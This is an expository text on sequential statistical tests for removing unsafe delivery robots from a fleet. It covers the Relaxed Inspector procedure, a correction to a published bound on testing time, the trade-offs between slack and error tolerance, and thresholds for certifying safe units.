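Removing a unit at its first failure makes sense when replacements are cheap and the failure is so severe that the operator would not accept a second one from the same unit. The rule limits each unit to one such failure. A robot that hits someone once in 250 deliveries will make 250 deliveries on average before it is removed, and it will hit one person. If the operator waited for stronger evidence, the robot could hit several people.

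Removal reduces the danger only if the units differ or the operator finds and fixes the cause. Suppose every robot, including the replacements, fails once in 1,000 deliveries. In a year with 3 million deliveries, the operator would replace about 3,000 robots and still have about 3,000 failures.

The rule is wrong for failures that even good robots sometimes have, such as late parcels, and for units that are expensive or hard to replace. It is also drastic when the unit is a program that the whole fleet shares, because one robot's failure means withdrawing the program from all 1,000. If the program fails once in a million deliveries, this will happen about every four months. An operator with an earlier version to fall back on might accept this if the failure could kill someone, but not if it only delays a delivery.

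## Removing a unit once the evidence against it is strong enough

An operator can make a robot's earlier passes count in its favor by removing it only when its evidence score is high enough. Castellano and colleagues call this procedure the Relaxed Inspector, since it tolerates a failure rate above zero:

1. List all K units as in service and set each unit's evidence score, Λ, to zero.
2. Choose one unit from the list and run one trial.
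3. If the unit fails, add ln(µ/(µ − ε)) to its score. If it passes, subtract ln((1 − µ + ε)/(1 − µ)).
4. If the score has reached ln(1/α), take the unit off the list for good.
5. Return to step 2.

In the running example, a failure adds 0.693 to a robot's score and a pass subtracts 0.054. With a false-removal tolerance of 0.10, the threshold is ln 10, or 2.303, so the operator removes a robot once its record is at least ten times as probable at a failure rate of 0.10 as at 0.05. A robot that completes 299 deliveries and fails the 300th has a score of about −15.5, so it stays in service.

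### Counting failures instead of adding logarithms

Only the number of trials n and the number of failures k affect the score, so the operator can turn the threshold into a limit on failures. Castellano and colleagues do this in their 2020 version. Rearranging the condition Λ ≥ ln(1/α) gives, for the running example,

k ≥ 3.08 + 0.0724n.

Three failures are never enough, because even three in a row only bring the score to 2.08. The earliest possible removal is therefore at trial 4, after four straight failures. At trial 100 the limit is 10.3, so it takes 11 failures. The same formula gives the last trial at which each further failure leads to removal:

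| Failure | Leads to removal if it comes by trial |
|---|---|
| 4th | 12 |
| 5th | 26 |
| 6th | 40 |
| 7th | 54 |
| 8th | 67 |
| 9th | 81 |
| 10th | 95 |
| 11th | 109 |

A technician could run the test from this table without computing a logarithm. Each extra failure buys about 14 more trials.

The share of failures that leads to removal shrinks as a unit completes more trials. The limit is 4 failures in 12 trials (33 percent), 11 in 100 (11 percent) and 76 in 1,000 (7.6 percent). The share approaches 7.24 percent, which is below the required 10 percent. At this rate, called the zero-drift failure rate, the score neither rises nor falls on average.

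### One record, delivery by delivery

Suppose a robot fails its 2nd, 5th, 7th and 11th deliveries:

| Delivery | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | −0.054 |
| 2 | fail | 0.639 |
| 3 | pass | 0.585 |
| 4 | pass | 0.531 |
| 5 | fail | 1.224 |
| 6 | pass | 1.170 |
| 7 | fail | 1.863 |
| 8 | pass | 1.809 |
| 9 | pass | 1.755 |
| 10 | pass | 1.701 |
| 11 | fail | 2.394 |

The score passes 2.303 at the 11th delivery, and the operator removes the robot. If the fourth failure had come at the 13th delivery instead, the score would have been 2.286, and the robot would have narrowly stayed in service. A fifth failure by the 26th delivery would then have led to its removal.

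The last failure took the score 0.091 past the threshold, an excess statisticians call the overshoot. The published bound on testing time is wrong because of this overshoot.

### Why every unsafe unit eventually goes

The score of a unit with failure rate p changes on average by

d(p) = p ln(µ/(µ − ε)) − (1 − p) ln((1 − µ + ε)/(1 − µ))

per trial. This average, the drift, increases with p, because a failure raises the score and a pass lowers it. At p = µ it equals kl(µ, µ − ε), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever there is some slack. So the drift is at least kl(µ, µ − ε) for every unit at or above the requirement.

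The law of large numbers implies that, as the number of independent trials grows, the score divided by the number of trials converges to d(p) with probability one. Since d(p) is positive, the score grows without limit, so it must eventually reach ln(1/α). The operator therefore removes every such unit with probability one, as long as the unit keeps getting trials.

Castellano and colleagues describe the test as inconclusive for gap units, but their argument implies that any unit with positive drift will eventually be removed. In the example, this covers every gap unit with a failure rate above 0.0724. A robot that fails 8 percent of its deliveries meets the requirement, but it will eventually be removed if testing continues without limit.

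### Why a good unit probably stays

The second guarantee is that a unit with a failure rate of at most µ − ε has at most an α chance of ever being removed, even if the operator tests it forever.

To prove this, it helps to go back from the score to the likelihood ratio itself, L = e^Λ. It starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by some number. For a unit with a failure rate of exactly µ − ε, the average multiplier is

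(µ − ε) × µ/(µ − ε) + (1 − µ + ε) × (1 − µ)/(1 − µ + ε) = µ + (1 − µ) = 1.

With the example's numbers, the ratio doubles 5 percent of the time and is multiplied by 0.947 the other 95 percent, for an average multiplier of 1. At a lower failure rate, the ratio doubles less often and the average multiplier falls below 1, for instance to 0.968 at a failure rate of 0.02.

The ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays a game that is fair or worse, and can never go into debt. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich: the chance that the fortune ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching c. Quitting cannot turn a fair game into a favorable one, so after n rounds the average fortune is still at most one dollar. Gamblers who have reached c hold at least c dollars, and the others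 hold at least zero. Hence

1 ≥ c × P(the fortune has reached c by round n).

This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching c. The operator removes a unit when its ratio reaches 1/α, so setting c = 1/α shows that the chance of removing a safe unit is at most α.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.05 is ever wrongly removed, so the operator can check the record after every delivery without exceeding the tolerance. If the operator instead ran an ordinary significance test at the 10 percent level after each delivery, every test would add another chance of wrongful removal, and eventually one would lead to the robot's removal.

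Castellano and colleagues use an older approach, following Wald. They group all possible histories by the record that leads to removal. In the example, each such record is at least ten times as probable at a failure rate of 0.10 as at 0.05. At a failure rate of 0.10, removal is certain, so the probabilities of these records add up to 1. At 0.05, they can therefore add up to at most one tenth. This approach needs a further argument for lower failure rates, which the gambler's version covers automatically.

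By Wald's argument, if every removal happened exactly at the threshold, the chance of removing a robot with a failure rate of 0.05 would be exactly 0.10, the full tolerance. The true chance is lower because the evidence overshoots the threshold, which makes the records that lead to removal more than ten times as probable at the higher failure rate as at 0.05. The usual approximation from renewal theory gives a chance of about 0.079.

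Robots with lower failure rates are much less likely to be removed. The gambler's argument also applies to the ratio raised to a power, provided that each trial multiplies the result by no more than 1 on average. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.02, this allows a power of 3.09. The robot is removed only if the ratio reaches 10, which means its 3.09th power reaches about 1,230, and the chance of that is at most one in 1,230. If the 250 good robots in the example have failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 0.05, the operator should expect to lose fewer than five of them, although the guarantee on the conservation ratio (an average of at least 1 − α) would allow 25 to be lost.

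### How many trials removal takes

Let T be the number of trials an unsafe unit gets before removal. Wald showed that when a process adds up independent steps and stops by a rule that does not look ahead, the average total equals the average number of steps times the average step. Here the total is the score at removal, so

E[Λ at removal] = E[T] × d(p).

It remains to limit the score at removal. One trial earlier the score was still below ln(1/α), or the operator would already have removed the unit. The last trial must have been a failure, because a pass lowers the score. So the final score is less than ln(1/α) + ln(µ/(µ − ε)). For any unit at or above the requirement, d(p) is at least kl(µ, µ − ε), and therefore

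E[T] ≤ [ln(1/α) + ln(µ/(µ − ε))] / kl(µ, µ − ε).

For the running example this is (2.303 + 0.693)/0.02065, or 145 trials.

Wald's identity requires the average number of trials before the test stops to be finite, which is part of what needs proving. The standard remedy is to cap the test at n trials, apply the identity to the capped test, and then let n grow. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) use this argument in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* for a different pair of distributions, where no observation can raise the score by more than ln 2. Their bound has the same form, with ln 2 added to ln(1/α).

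#### An error in the published bound

Castellano and colleagues print a smaller bound,

E[T] ≤ 1 + ln(1/α) / kl(µ, µ − ε),

which is 112.5 trials in the example. Their proof splits the final score into the score before the last trial and the change on the last trial. It then gives that change its ordinary average value, d(p), as though the last trial were a typical one. But the last trial is always a failure and adds the full ln(µ/(µ − ε)), which is 0.693 here instead of 0.021. The same step appears in both the 2020 and the 2023 versions.

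The error is easy to see with extreme settings, such as µ = 0.1, µ − ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.5. The divergence is then 0.596 and the threshold is 0.693, so the printed formula gives an average of at most 2.2 trials. But the test cannot end before the first failure, and a unit with a failure rate of 0.1 takes ten trials on average to fail. The corrected formula gives an upper limit of 12.8. The true average is slightly above ten, because one failure adds 6.9 to the score, which is enough for removal if it comes within the first 60 trials.

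The printed bound is also too low for the running example, though by less. For a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.10, the bound would hold only if the average overshoot were at most 0.021. Renewal theory gives an average overshoot of about 0.25, so the true average is about 124 trials.

Simulation did not reveal the error. Castellano and colleagues ran the test with these same settings on 1,000 simulated machines and found that the average testing time of the unsafe ones was below the printed bound. Those machines had failure rates spread between 0.10 and 0.20, and most failed often enough to be removed quickly. Averaging over that range gives between 47 and 61 trials per unsafe machine, far below either bound. Castellano and colleagues attributed the difference to this spread and expected the bound to become tight for machines right at the limit, but the average for those machines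 exceeds it.

The correction also raises the bound on total exposure. With M unsafe units, the average total exposure is at most M times the bound for one unit. For the 500 unsafe robots in the example, that is about 72,500 deliveries, instead of the 56,200 given by the printed formula. The expected exposure is nearer 24,000 to 31,000. Under the first-failure rule, each unsafe robot made only about seven deliveries, so keeping nearly all the good robots means allowing 40 to 54 more deliveries by each bad one.

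The paper's main conclusion still holds. The average is finite, and the operator can compute an upper bound on it in advance from µ, ε and α alone, which was impossible under the first-failure rule.

### From an average to a deadline

Removing an unsafe robot takes at most 145 trials on average, but individual robots can take longer, as a small number did in the simulation. An operator planning for the public's safety will want to know how long the slowest removals can take.

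A unit that is still in service after t trials has a likelihood ratio below 1/α, so the quantity 1/√L is above √α. This quantity is never negative, and its average is easy to compute. For a unit with a failure rate of exactly µ, each trial multiplies it on average by

r = µ√((µ − ε)/µ) + (1 − µ)√((1 − µ + ε)/(1 − µ)) = √(µ(µ − ε)) + √((1 − µ)(1 − µ + ε)).

This number is less than 1 whenever the slack is positive. Because the trials are independent, the average of 1/√L after t trials is r^t. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a level b with probability at most m/b. Therefore

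P(the unit survives t trials) ≤ r^t / √α.

Each failure lowers 1/√L and each pass raises it. Units with a failure rate above µ therefore have an even smaller average value of 1/√L, so the same limit applies to them.

In the example, r is 0.99537, and setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives t = 1,242, rounded up. An unsafe robot therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of being removed within 1,242 deliveries, or about five months at 3,000 deliveries a year. This is more than eight times the bound on the average, but the formula is conservative and the true 99 percent point comes earlier.

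Robots with failure rates well above the requirement have much shorter deadlines. At a failure rate of 0.20, the average multiplier of 1/√L is 0.963, and the same calculation gives 155 deliveries. The long deadline is needed for robots that barely fail to qualify, and these robots do the least extra harm per delivery.

The deadline limits how long an unsafe robot stays in the fleet, but outlasting the deadline does not certify a robot as safe. To certify safety, the operator needs a second threshold, this one for evidence that a robot is safe.

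### Tests of power one

The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. In fleet screening, the hypothesis is that a unit's failure rate is at most µ − ε, and removing the unit means rejecting that hypothesis. The test removes every unsafe unit with probability one. Statisticians had studied tests with this property for half a century before anyone applied them to a fleet of machines.

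Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, describes the origin of tests that can reject a hypothesis but never accept it. Wald's original test has two boundaries for the likelihood ratio, one for each decision. Moving the lower boundary to zero makes acceptance impossible, because the ratio never reaches zero. The Relaxed Inspector applies the resulting test to each unit. The construction is simple when there are two fixed failure rates. In 1967, Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins took on the harder problem of finding tests that would detect any value above a limit, however slightly above.

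*A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry* (Burdick, 1973) credits Darling and Robbins with introducing tests that may never stop, particularly for pass-fail data, and calls them tests of Robbins type. Over the following years, Robbins and David Siegmund developed the theory, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman called "a remarkable achievement."

Lai adds that limits on time and resources have made open-ended tests infeasible. That is a fair objection for a laboratory or a clinical trial, where every observation costs money and someone is waiting for an answer. It has less force for a fleet of working robots, because each delivery is a trial whether or not anyone is running a test, and the operator pays only for scoring the result. The objection still applies when the trials are staged in a test yard or a person has to judge each outcome.

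### How close the test comes to the minimum

Some other removal rule might find unsafe units faster while protecting good ones equally well. There is a limit to how much faster. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any rule which stops with probability one on an unsafe unit, and with probability at most α on every protected unit, needs on average at least ln(1/α) divided by the divergence between the unsafe unit and the nearest protected one. Their theorem holds for any α and for very general kinds of data. For pass-fail trials and a unit at exactly µ, the lower bound is

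E[T] ≥ ln(1/α) / kl(µ, µ − ε).

To prove the bound in this case, let Λ be the evidence score when any rule that meets the two conditions removes the unit. For each record that ends in removal, e^(−Λ) is the record's probability at µ − ε divided by its probability at µ. The average of e^(−Λ) over the records of a unit with failure rate µ is therefore the total probability of removal at µ − ε, which is at most α. Because the exponential function is convex, e^(−E[Λ]) is no larger than this average, so the average score E[Λ] is at least ln(1/α). By Wald's identity, E[Λ] also equals E[T] × kl(µ, µ − ε), and dividing by the divergence gives the bound E[T] ≥ ln(1/α) / kl(µ, µ − ε).

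In the example the minimum is 111.5 trials. The Relaxed Inspector takes about 124 and can never average more than 145, so no other test could save more than about a tenth of the trials on a robot at exactly 0.10. The corrected upper bound is 30 percent above the minimum with α at 0.10 and 15 percent above with α at 0.01. This percentage shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter because the overshoot stays the same size while the threshold rises. The published bound was only one trial above the theoretical minimum, which would be surprisingly tight for a test whose score rises in jumps of 0.693.

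The test is less efficient for robots whose failure rate is far above the requirement. At a failure rate of 0.20, the minimum is 2.303/kl(0.20, 0.05), or 16.5 trials, while the Relaxed Inspector takes between 24 and 31. It keeps comparing 0.10 with 0.05, although comparing 0.20 with 0.05 would by then be more informative.

Later papers adapt the comparison to the unit in several ways. One is to compute a likelihood ratio for each of many possible unsafe rates and take a weighted average of the ratios. Another is to replace µ in each trial's multiplier with an estimate from the earlier trials. Both keep the average multiplier at 1 for a unit at µ − ε, so Ville's inequality still limits false removals. Robbins and Siegmund (1974), in *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One*, approximated the testing times of their tests and compared them with the weighted averages. Lorden (1973),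 in *Open-Ended Tests for Koopman-Darmois Families*, built the ratio from the unsafe rate that best fits the record, and the testing time came within a multiple of ln ln(1/α) of the minimum.

Adapting raises the threshold that each ratio must reach on its own. If the operator gives equal weight to 0.10 and 0.20, either ratio alone has to reach 20 instead of 10 to trigger a removal. With a tolerance of α = 0.10, this cancels most of the gain on the worst robots and slows the removal of those near the requirement, so the simple test is a reasonable choice. A more elaborate test is easier to justify when α is very small, because the records are longer and there is more room to shorten them.

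### Why no test can do without slack

No rule can remove every robot at 0.10 or above while protecting every robot below 0.10. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$* that when protected units can come arbitrarily close to an unsafe one, the chance of ever removing the unsafe unit is no higher than α.

Their argument concerns a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.10. For any number of trials n, there is a protected robot with a failure rate so close to 0.10 that the probability of any event in the first n trials differs by at most 1/√(2n) between the two. The rule removes the protected robot with probability at most α, so it removes the other by trial n with probability at most α + 1/√(2n). This bound falls to α as n grows. If α is 0.10, the robot that should certainly be removed has at least a 90 percent chance of staying forever.

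A rule that protects every robot with a failure rate of 0.10 or less can still remove any given robot above that rate, but slowly. For a failure rate of 0.11, the divergence from 0.10 is 0.00054, so even the best rule takes at least 4,265 trials on average, well over a year of deliveries. With a slack of 0.05, the Relaxed Inspector removes the same robot in at most 107 trials on average.

Farrell showed in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests* (1964) that a test without slack needs even more trials close to the boundary. If there is any chance that the test never stops for a unit exactly on the boundary, the average number of trials for nearby units grows faster than one over the square of their distance from it. The extra factor is a double logarithm, which grows very slowly, so the number of trials depends mostly on the squared distance, and halving the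 distance roughly quadruples the number of trials.

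## Setting the slack and error tolerance against the cost of testing

The operator has to choose some slack, and a narrow one is expensive. For a requirement of 0.10, the corrected bound gives these limits on the average number of trials that an unsafe unit makes before its removal:

| Slack (ε) | α = 0.10 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,073 | 7,968 | 11,863 |
| 0.02 | 997 | 1,906 | 2,815 |
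| 0.03 | 432 | 806 | 1,180 |
| 0.05 | 145 | 257 | 368 |
| 0.08 | 46 | 74 | 101 |

Narrowing the slack from 0.05 to 0.02 makes the limit almost seven times as large, while tightening the false-removal tolerance from 0.10 to 0.01 less than doubles it.

A stricter error tolerance α adds few trials only when the slack is wide. The removal threshold is ln(1/α), so each tenfold cut in α raises it by 2.30. To gain that much more evidence, a robot with a failure rate of 0.10 needs another 111 trials on average at a slack of 0.05, and another 909 at a slack of 0.02.

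A better test would not lower these figures much. Agrawal and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that any rule with a slack of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.10 needs at least 909 trials on average for a robot at 0.10, and the figure in the table is 997.

### Where the evidence score stands still

The cost of slack is easiest to understand from the failure rate at which the score has no tendency to move. Write u for what a failure adds to the score, ln(µ/(µ − ε)), and v for what a pass subtracts, ln((1 − µ + ε)/(1 − µ)). The average change per trial is zero when pu = (1 − p)v, which gives the zero-drift failure rate:

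p₀ = v / (u + v).

In the running example this is 0.0541/(0.6931 + 0.0541), or 0.0724. The tolerance α does not appear in the formula, so making it stricter does not change p₀.

The average change in score for any other unit is then

d(p) = (u + v)(p − p₀).

The first factor is the difference between the effect of one failure and the effect of one pass. The second is how far the unit's failure rate lies above the zero-drift rate. For a unit at the requirement, both shrink roughly in proportion to the slack. When the slack is small, u + v is close to ε/(µ(1 − µ)) and µ − p₀ is close to ε/2. The evidence per trial is therefore close to ε²/(2µ(1 − µ)), so the cost of testing grows roughly as 1/ε².

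Narrowing the slack from 0.05 to 0.02 cuts the first factor from 0.747 to 0.245 and the second from 0.0276 to 0.0103, so the score of a robot at 0.10 climbs about an eighth as fast. The bound grows slightly less than eightfold because the last failure also pushes the score less far past the threshold. Removal takes four straight failures with the wider slack and eleven with the narrower one.

### Clearly unsafe units leave sooner

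The figures in the table apply to robots right at the limit, which are the hardest to catch. With the running settings, catching a robot with a failure rate of 0.10 takes at most 145 trials on average, compared with at most about 52 for one at 0.15 and about 31 for one at 0.20. Castellano and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that using a robot's own drift gives a tighter bound. They preferred the looser one because the operator does not know the robot's failure rate and can compute a bound only from the settings.

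Narrowing the slack also increases the number of trials by a smaller factor for bad robots than for borderline ones. At a failure rate of 0.20, going from a slack of 0.05 to 0.02 raises the limit from 31 trials to 93, a factor of three, compared with seven for borderline robots. The 2020 paper illustrates a narrow slack of 0.02, with a tolerance of 0.05, using three simulated machines that each fail 20 percent of the time. The test removed all three. The formulas predict an average of 111 to 119 trials for such a machine.

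An operator who expects most unsafe units to be very unsafe can therefore choose a narrower slack than they would from the table alone. In the fleet of 1,000, where the failure rates of unsafe robots are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.20, narrowing the slack to 0.02 roughly quadruples the average exposure per unsafe robot, from about 54 deliveries to about 233.

### What happens to the gap units

The fate of a gap unit, one with a failure rate between 0.05 and 0.10, depends on which side of the zero-drift rate it falls:

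| Failure rate | Chance of eventual removal | Average deliveries before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 to 10% | |
| 0.06 | 21 to 30% | |
| 0.065 | 40 to 50% | |
| 0.07 | 75 to 80% | |
| 0.0724 | certain | no finite average |
| 0.075 | certain | 1,170 to 1,520 |
| 0.08 | certain | 400 to 525 |
| 0.09 | certain | 175 to 227 |

The ranges allow for the last failure taking the score between 0 and 0.693 past the threshold. The chances in the first four rows come from applying the gambler's argument to the likelihood ratio raised to the power that makes the game exactly fair at each row's failure rate.

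A robot with a failure rate above 0.0724 will eventually be removed. At 3,000 deliveries a year, one that fails 9 percent of them typically lasts less than a month. At exactly 0.0724 the score has no trend. It will still reach the threshold eventually, but the average wait is infinite, as in a fair coin-tossing game played until a particular player is a fixed sum ahead. Below 0.0724 the score drifts downward, and a robot that isn't removed early will probably never be removed. The probability of wrongful removal is capped at 0.10 for failure rates up to 0.05. Above 0.05 the cap rises, reaching one at 0.0724.

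Increasing the slack widens the gap and lowers the zero-drift rate. With a slack of 0.02, the zero-drift rate is 0.0897. With a slack of 0.08, it falls to 0.0503, so the operator would eventually remove every robot that fails more than about one delivery in twenty. In both cases, a little over half of the gap lies above the zero-drift rate.

Ordinary two-sided tests, which end by accepting or rejecting a unit, are also slow when its true failure rate lies between the two rates being compared. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* lists average trial counts for many pairs of failure rates, with error risks of 5 and 10 percent. To tell a rate of 0.01 from one of 0.02, the test takes 639 trials on average if the lower rate is true and 607 if the higher one is. If the true rate is 0.0144, the zero-drift rate for that pair, it takes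 925. Raising the higher rate from 0.02 to 0.04 cuts the 607 trials to 92. A two-sided test eventually reaches a decision on a unit with an in-between rate, while the one-sided test either removes the unit or keeps testing it.

### What the simulations varied

In both papers, Castellano and colleagues checked these trade-offs on their simulated fleet of 1,000 machines, averaging 16 runs for each combination of slack and tolerance.

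In the 2023 version, Castellano and colleagues let each run continue until the test had removed every unsafe machine. They then plotted the conservation ratio, and the exposure divided by the number of machines in the fleet, against the slack, with one curve for each tolerance. The second quantity should be between 24 and 31 at the running settings. Both quantities fall as the slack or the tolerance grows, which means that looser settings remove unsafe machines after fewer trials but lose more of the protected ones.

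The 2020 paper also tracks both quantities over time at a slack of 0.05. The curves rise or fall at first and then level off. Castellano and colleagues take this as a sign that the test has found all the unsafe machines and has stopped discarding safe ones. They are right about the unsafe machines, but the curves cannot show that the test has stopped discarding safe ones. Exposure counts only trials of unsafe machines, and the share kept counts only protected machines among the survivors. A machine with a failure rate of 0.075 is in neither group, so the operator could go on losing machines like it long after both curves level off.

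### The same fleet by hand

The operator can calculate the missing losses. About 500 of the 1,000 robots are unsafe, 250 are protected and 250 lie in the gap, with five in every interval of 0.001.

Testing eventually removes all the unsafe robots, along with two to four of the protected ones. Of the gap robots, about 138 have failure rates between 0.0724 and 0.10 and are certain to be removed. The other 112 each have some chance of staying, and about 40 of them are removed. The final fleet has about 320 robots, nearly 250 of them protected and about 70 from the gap.

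The operator has therefore lost about 180 of the 500 robots that met the requirement. The settings permit almost all of these losses because the guarantee does not cover gap units. A tolerance of 0.10 does not mean that the operator will lose at most a tenth of the safe robots.

### Two ways to count the robots kept

The 2020 paper makes that misreading easy because its main measure of success mixes the two groups. Its safety ratio divides the number of protected machines still in service by the number of all safe machines, including those in the gap. The paper states that the average ratio is at least 1 − α, which is 0.90 in the example. But the ratio is 250/500 before the first delivery and can only fall, so the guarantee fails from the start. If the numerator also counted surviving gap robots, the ratio would start at 1 but still end near 0.63.

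This appears to be an error only in the formula. The paper's text correctly limits the guarantee to keeping a proportion 1 − α of the machines that clear the requirement by the full slack. It also describes the guaranteed minimum as loose compared with the simulated curves, so the curves must have lain above it. That would be impossible with the printed formula, so the plots presumably used the protected machines as the denominator.

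The 2023 definition repairs the formula. Its conservation ratio counts only protected machines, both above and below the line, so gap units drop out and the guarantee follows directly from the limit on each machine's removal. (One oddity remains. The definition sets the ratio to zero if a fleet has no protected machines at all, and in that case the guarantee fails for no interesting reason.)

In the example fleet, the conservation ratio ends at about 0.99, well above the guaranteed 0.90, even though the screening removes more than a third of the safe robots. The ratio is the right way to check that the test works as designed, but the operator also needs the number of gap units lost to decide whether the design suits the fleet.

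### Putting prices on the two kinds of loss

Wald left it to the investigator to decide which risks are acceptable. One way to decide is to assign a cost to every outcome and choose the settings with the lowest expected total. *Sequential multiple hypothesis testing in presence of control variables* (2008) uses the standard formula, which adds the average cost of the observations to the expected losses from wrong decisions for each possible state of the world, then weights each total by that state's probability. *Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses* (2007) adapts this formula to tests that can only reject. It charges for observations when the test ought to stop and for stopping when the test ought to continue. It also charges for each stage of testing, which would matter to an operator who pays for every review of the records.

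For a fleet, this becomes

total cost = w × exposure + R × (safe units lost),

where w is the harm done by one trial of an unsafe unit and R is the price of losing a safe one.

If the fleet contained only two kinds of unit, M at the requirement and G at µ − ε, the best tolerance would have a simple formula. Ignoring overshoot, the average cost is M × w × ln(1/α)/kl(µ, µ − ε) + G × R × α. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

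α = (M × w) / (G × R × kl(µ, µ − ε)).

When there are twice as many unsafe units as good ones, the slack is 0.05, and losing a unit counts as much as 1,000 unsafe trials, the best error tolerance is 0.097, almost exactly the running value. If losing a unit counts as much as 10,000 unsafe trials, the best tolerance drops to 0.0097.

The formula also gives the odds at which to remove a unit. Multiplying the odds that a unit is unsafe before testing, M/G, by the likelihood ratio at removal, 1/α, gives R × kl(µ, µ − ε)/w, which does not depend on the fleet's make-up. In the first example, the operator should remove a unit once the odds that it is unsafe reach about 21 to 1. Lerche (1986), in *The Shape of Bayes Tests of Power One*, found a similar rule for a continuously varying measurement with an unknown trend and no slack. When the cost of observation depends on the unknown trend in a natural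 way, it is approximately optimal to stop once the hypothesis has become improbable enough. The cost of testing a fleet behaves like this, since a trial does more harm the worse the unit is.

The cost of running a trial matters less than it might seem in a working fleet. Some robot has to make each delivery, and scoring the result costs the same whichever robot it is, so the expense is nearly equal under all settings. In a test yard it is a real constraint. The textbook treatment by Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, has the tester pay for each observation and continue only while the expected benefit of another one exceeds its cost. Doubling that cost should make the tester decide sooner and be wrong more often. (Coleman's own simulation is no guide to how much, because the printed code updates the tester's belief without using the observation.)

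### A procedure for choosing the settings

The two-unit formula takes the slack as given and ignores the gap. For a real fleet the operator has to choose slack and tolerance together, after fixing the requirement from the harm budget:

1. Price an unsafe trial. In the example fleet, unsafe robots fail 15 percent of their deliveries on average, and the robots that stay fail about 3 percent, so each delivery by an unsafe robot brings about 0.12 extra failures. If a failure costs $50, w is $6.
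2. Price a lost safe unit, including the trouble of replacing it. If replacements come from the same supply, only about 320 in 1,000 will last, so filling one place takes about three robots and 85 unsafe deliveries. At $1,800 per robot and $6 per unsafe delivery, R is about $6,000.
3. Divide the second price by the first. Here a lost robot is worth 1,000 unsafe deliveries.
4. Estimate how failure rates are spread across the fleet, from a pilot or an earlier generation of machines. For several pairs of slack and tolerance, calculate the exposure and the number of safe units lost.
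5. Choose the pair with the lowest total cost, then check that it fits the budget for trials.

For the example fleet, the fourth step gives these approximate totals, using the middle of each calculated range:

| Slack | Tolerance | Deliveries by unsafe robots | Safe robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 27,000 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 51,000 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 64,000 | 90 |
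| 0.02 | 0.10 | 117,000 | 70 |

If losing a robot counts as much as 1,000 unsafe deliveries, the fourth pair has the lowest total loss, equivalent to 154,000 unsafe deliveries, compared with 207,000 for the running settings. Because the slack is so narrow, the high tolerance of 0.30 applies to robots with failure rates near 0.08. Robots with failure rates of 0.05 or below have less than a 0.5% chance of being removed.

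Cutting the tolerance to 0.01 while keeping the slack at 0.05 is never the cheapest of the five options, at any price. It nearly doubles the exposure and saves only about 20 robots, because 138 of the losses are gap robots above the zero-drift rate, which would be lost at any tolerance. An operator who wants to keep more safe robots should usually narrow the slack first, and may be able to loosen the tolerance at the same time.

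Which of the other choices is cheapest depends on how many unsafe deliveries a lost robot is worth. The widest slack is cheapest below roughly 130, the running settings from there to about 400, the fourth pair up to about 3,000, and the last pair beyond that. More harmful failures therefore justify a wider slack and more lost robots. If each failure costs $500 instead of $50, w rises to $60 and a lost robot is worth only about 180 unsafe deliveries, so the running settings are the cheapest of the five. If the slack is widened until it equals the requirement, the operator is back to removing every robot at its first failure.

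The budget in the fifth step can override all of this. Suppose the trials are staged at $10 each and the operator can spend $3,000 per robot, which buys 300 trials. A slack of 0.02 is then too expensive, because even with a tolerance of 0.30, any test would average at least 475 trials on a robot at 0.10. The running settings fit the budget, with an average of about 124 trials, although roughly one in twelve robots at exactly 0.10 would still be in service when the money ran out.

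## Certifying the units that remain

The one-sided test removes unsafe robots but has no outcome that certifies a robot as safe. With the running settings, removal takes at least four failures, so after three deliveries each, all 500 unsafe robots are still in service. A robot that has made three deliveries has the same status as one that has made 2,000 with few failures, although the operator knows far more about the second.

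An operator who wants to send the best robots into busier streets has to distinguish robots with strong evidence of safety from those that just haven't been removed yet. This requires three states instead of two. The operator removes a robot when the evidence against it is strong enough, certifies it when the evidence for it is strong enough, and treats it as undecided until then.

### A second threshold

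Wald's original test has a threshold on each side. The evidence score Λ falls with every pass, and the operator certifies a robot when the score has fallen far enough. With a false-certification tolerance β, the rule after each trial is:

- If Λ ≥ ln(1/α), remove the unit.
- If Λ ≤ −ln(1/β), certify it.
- Otherwise, run another trial.

If β is 0.05, the lower threshold is −2.996. A robot reaches this threshold when its record is at least 20 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.05 as at 0.10.

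The gambler's argument that limits false removals also limits false certifications when the likelihood ratio is inverted. For a robot that fails 10 percent of its deliveries, a failure halves the inverted ratio and a pass multiplies it by 1.056. The average multiplier is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1.056, or 1, and it is lower for robots that fail more often. The chance that the inverted ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20. The limit on false removals still holds, because the second threshold only ends some tests sooner.

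As with removal, the operator can work from a table of counts:

| Failures so far | Earliest certification |
|---|---|
| 0 | trial 56 |
| 1 | trial 70 |
| 2 | trial 84 |
| 3 | trial 97 |
| 4 | trial 111 |
| 5 | trial 125 |
| 10 | trial 194 |

Certification takes at least 56 passes and removal at least four failures, because one pass is much weaker evidence than one failure. Similarly, in RAC's example, with failure rates of 0.095 and 0.181 and a 12.8 percent risk of each type of error, the earliest possible acceptance comes after 20 straight passes and the earliest rejection after four straight failures.

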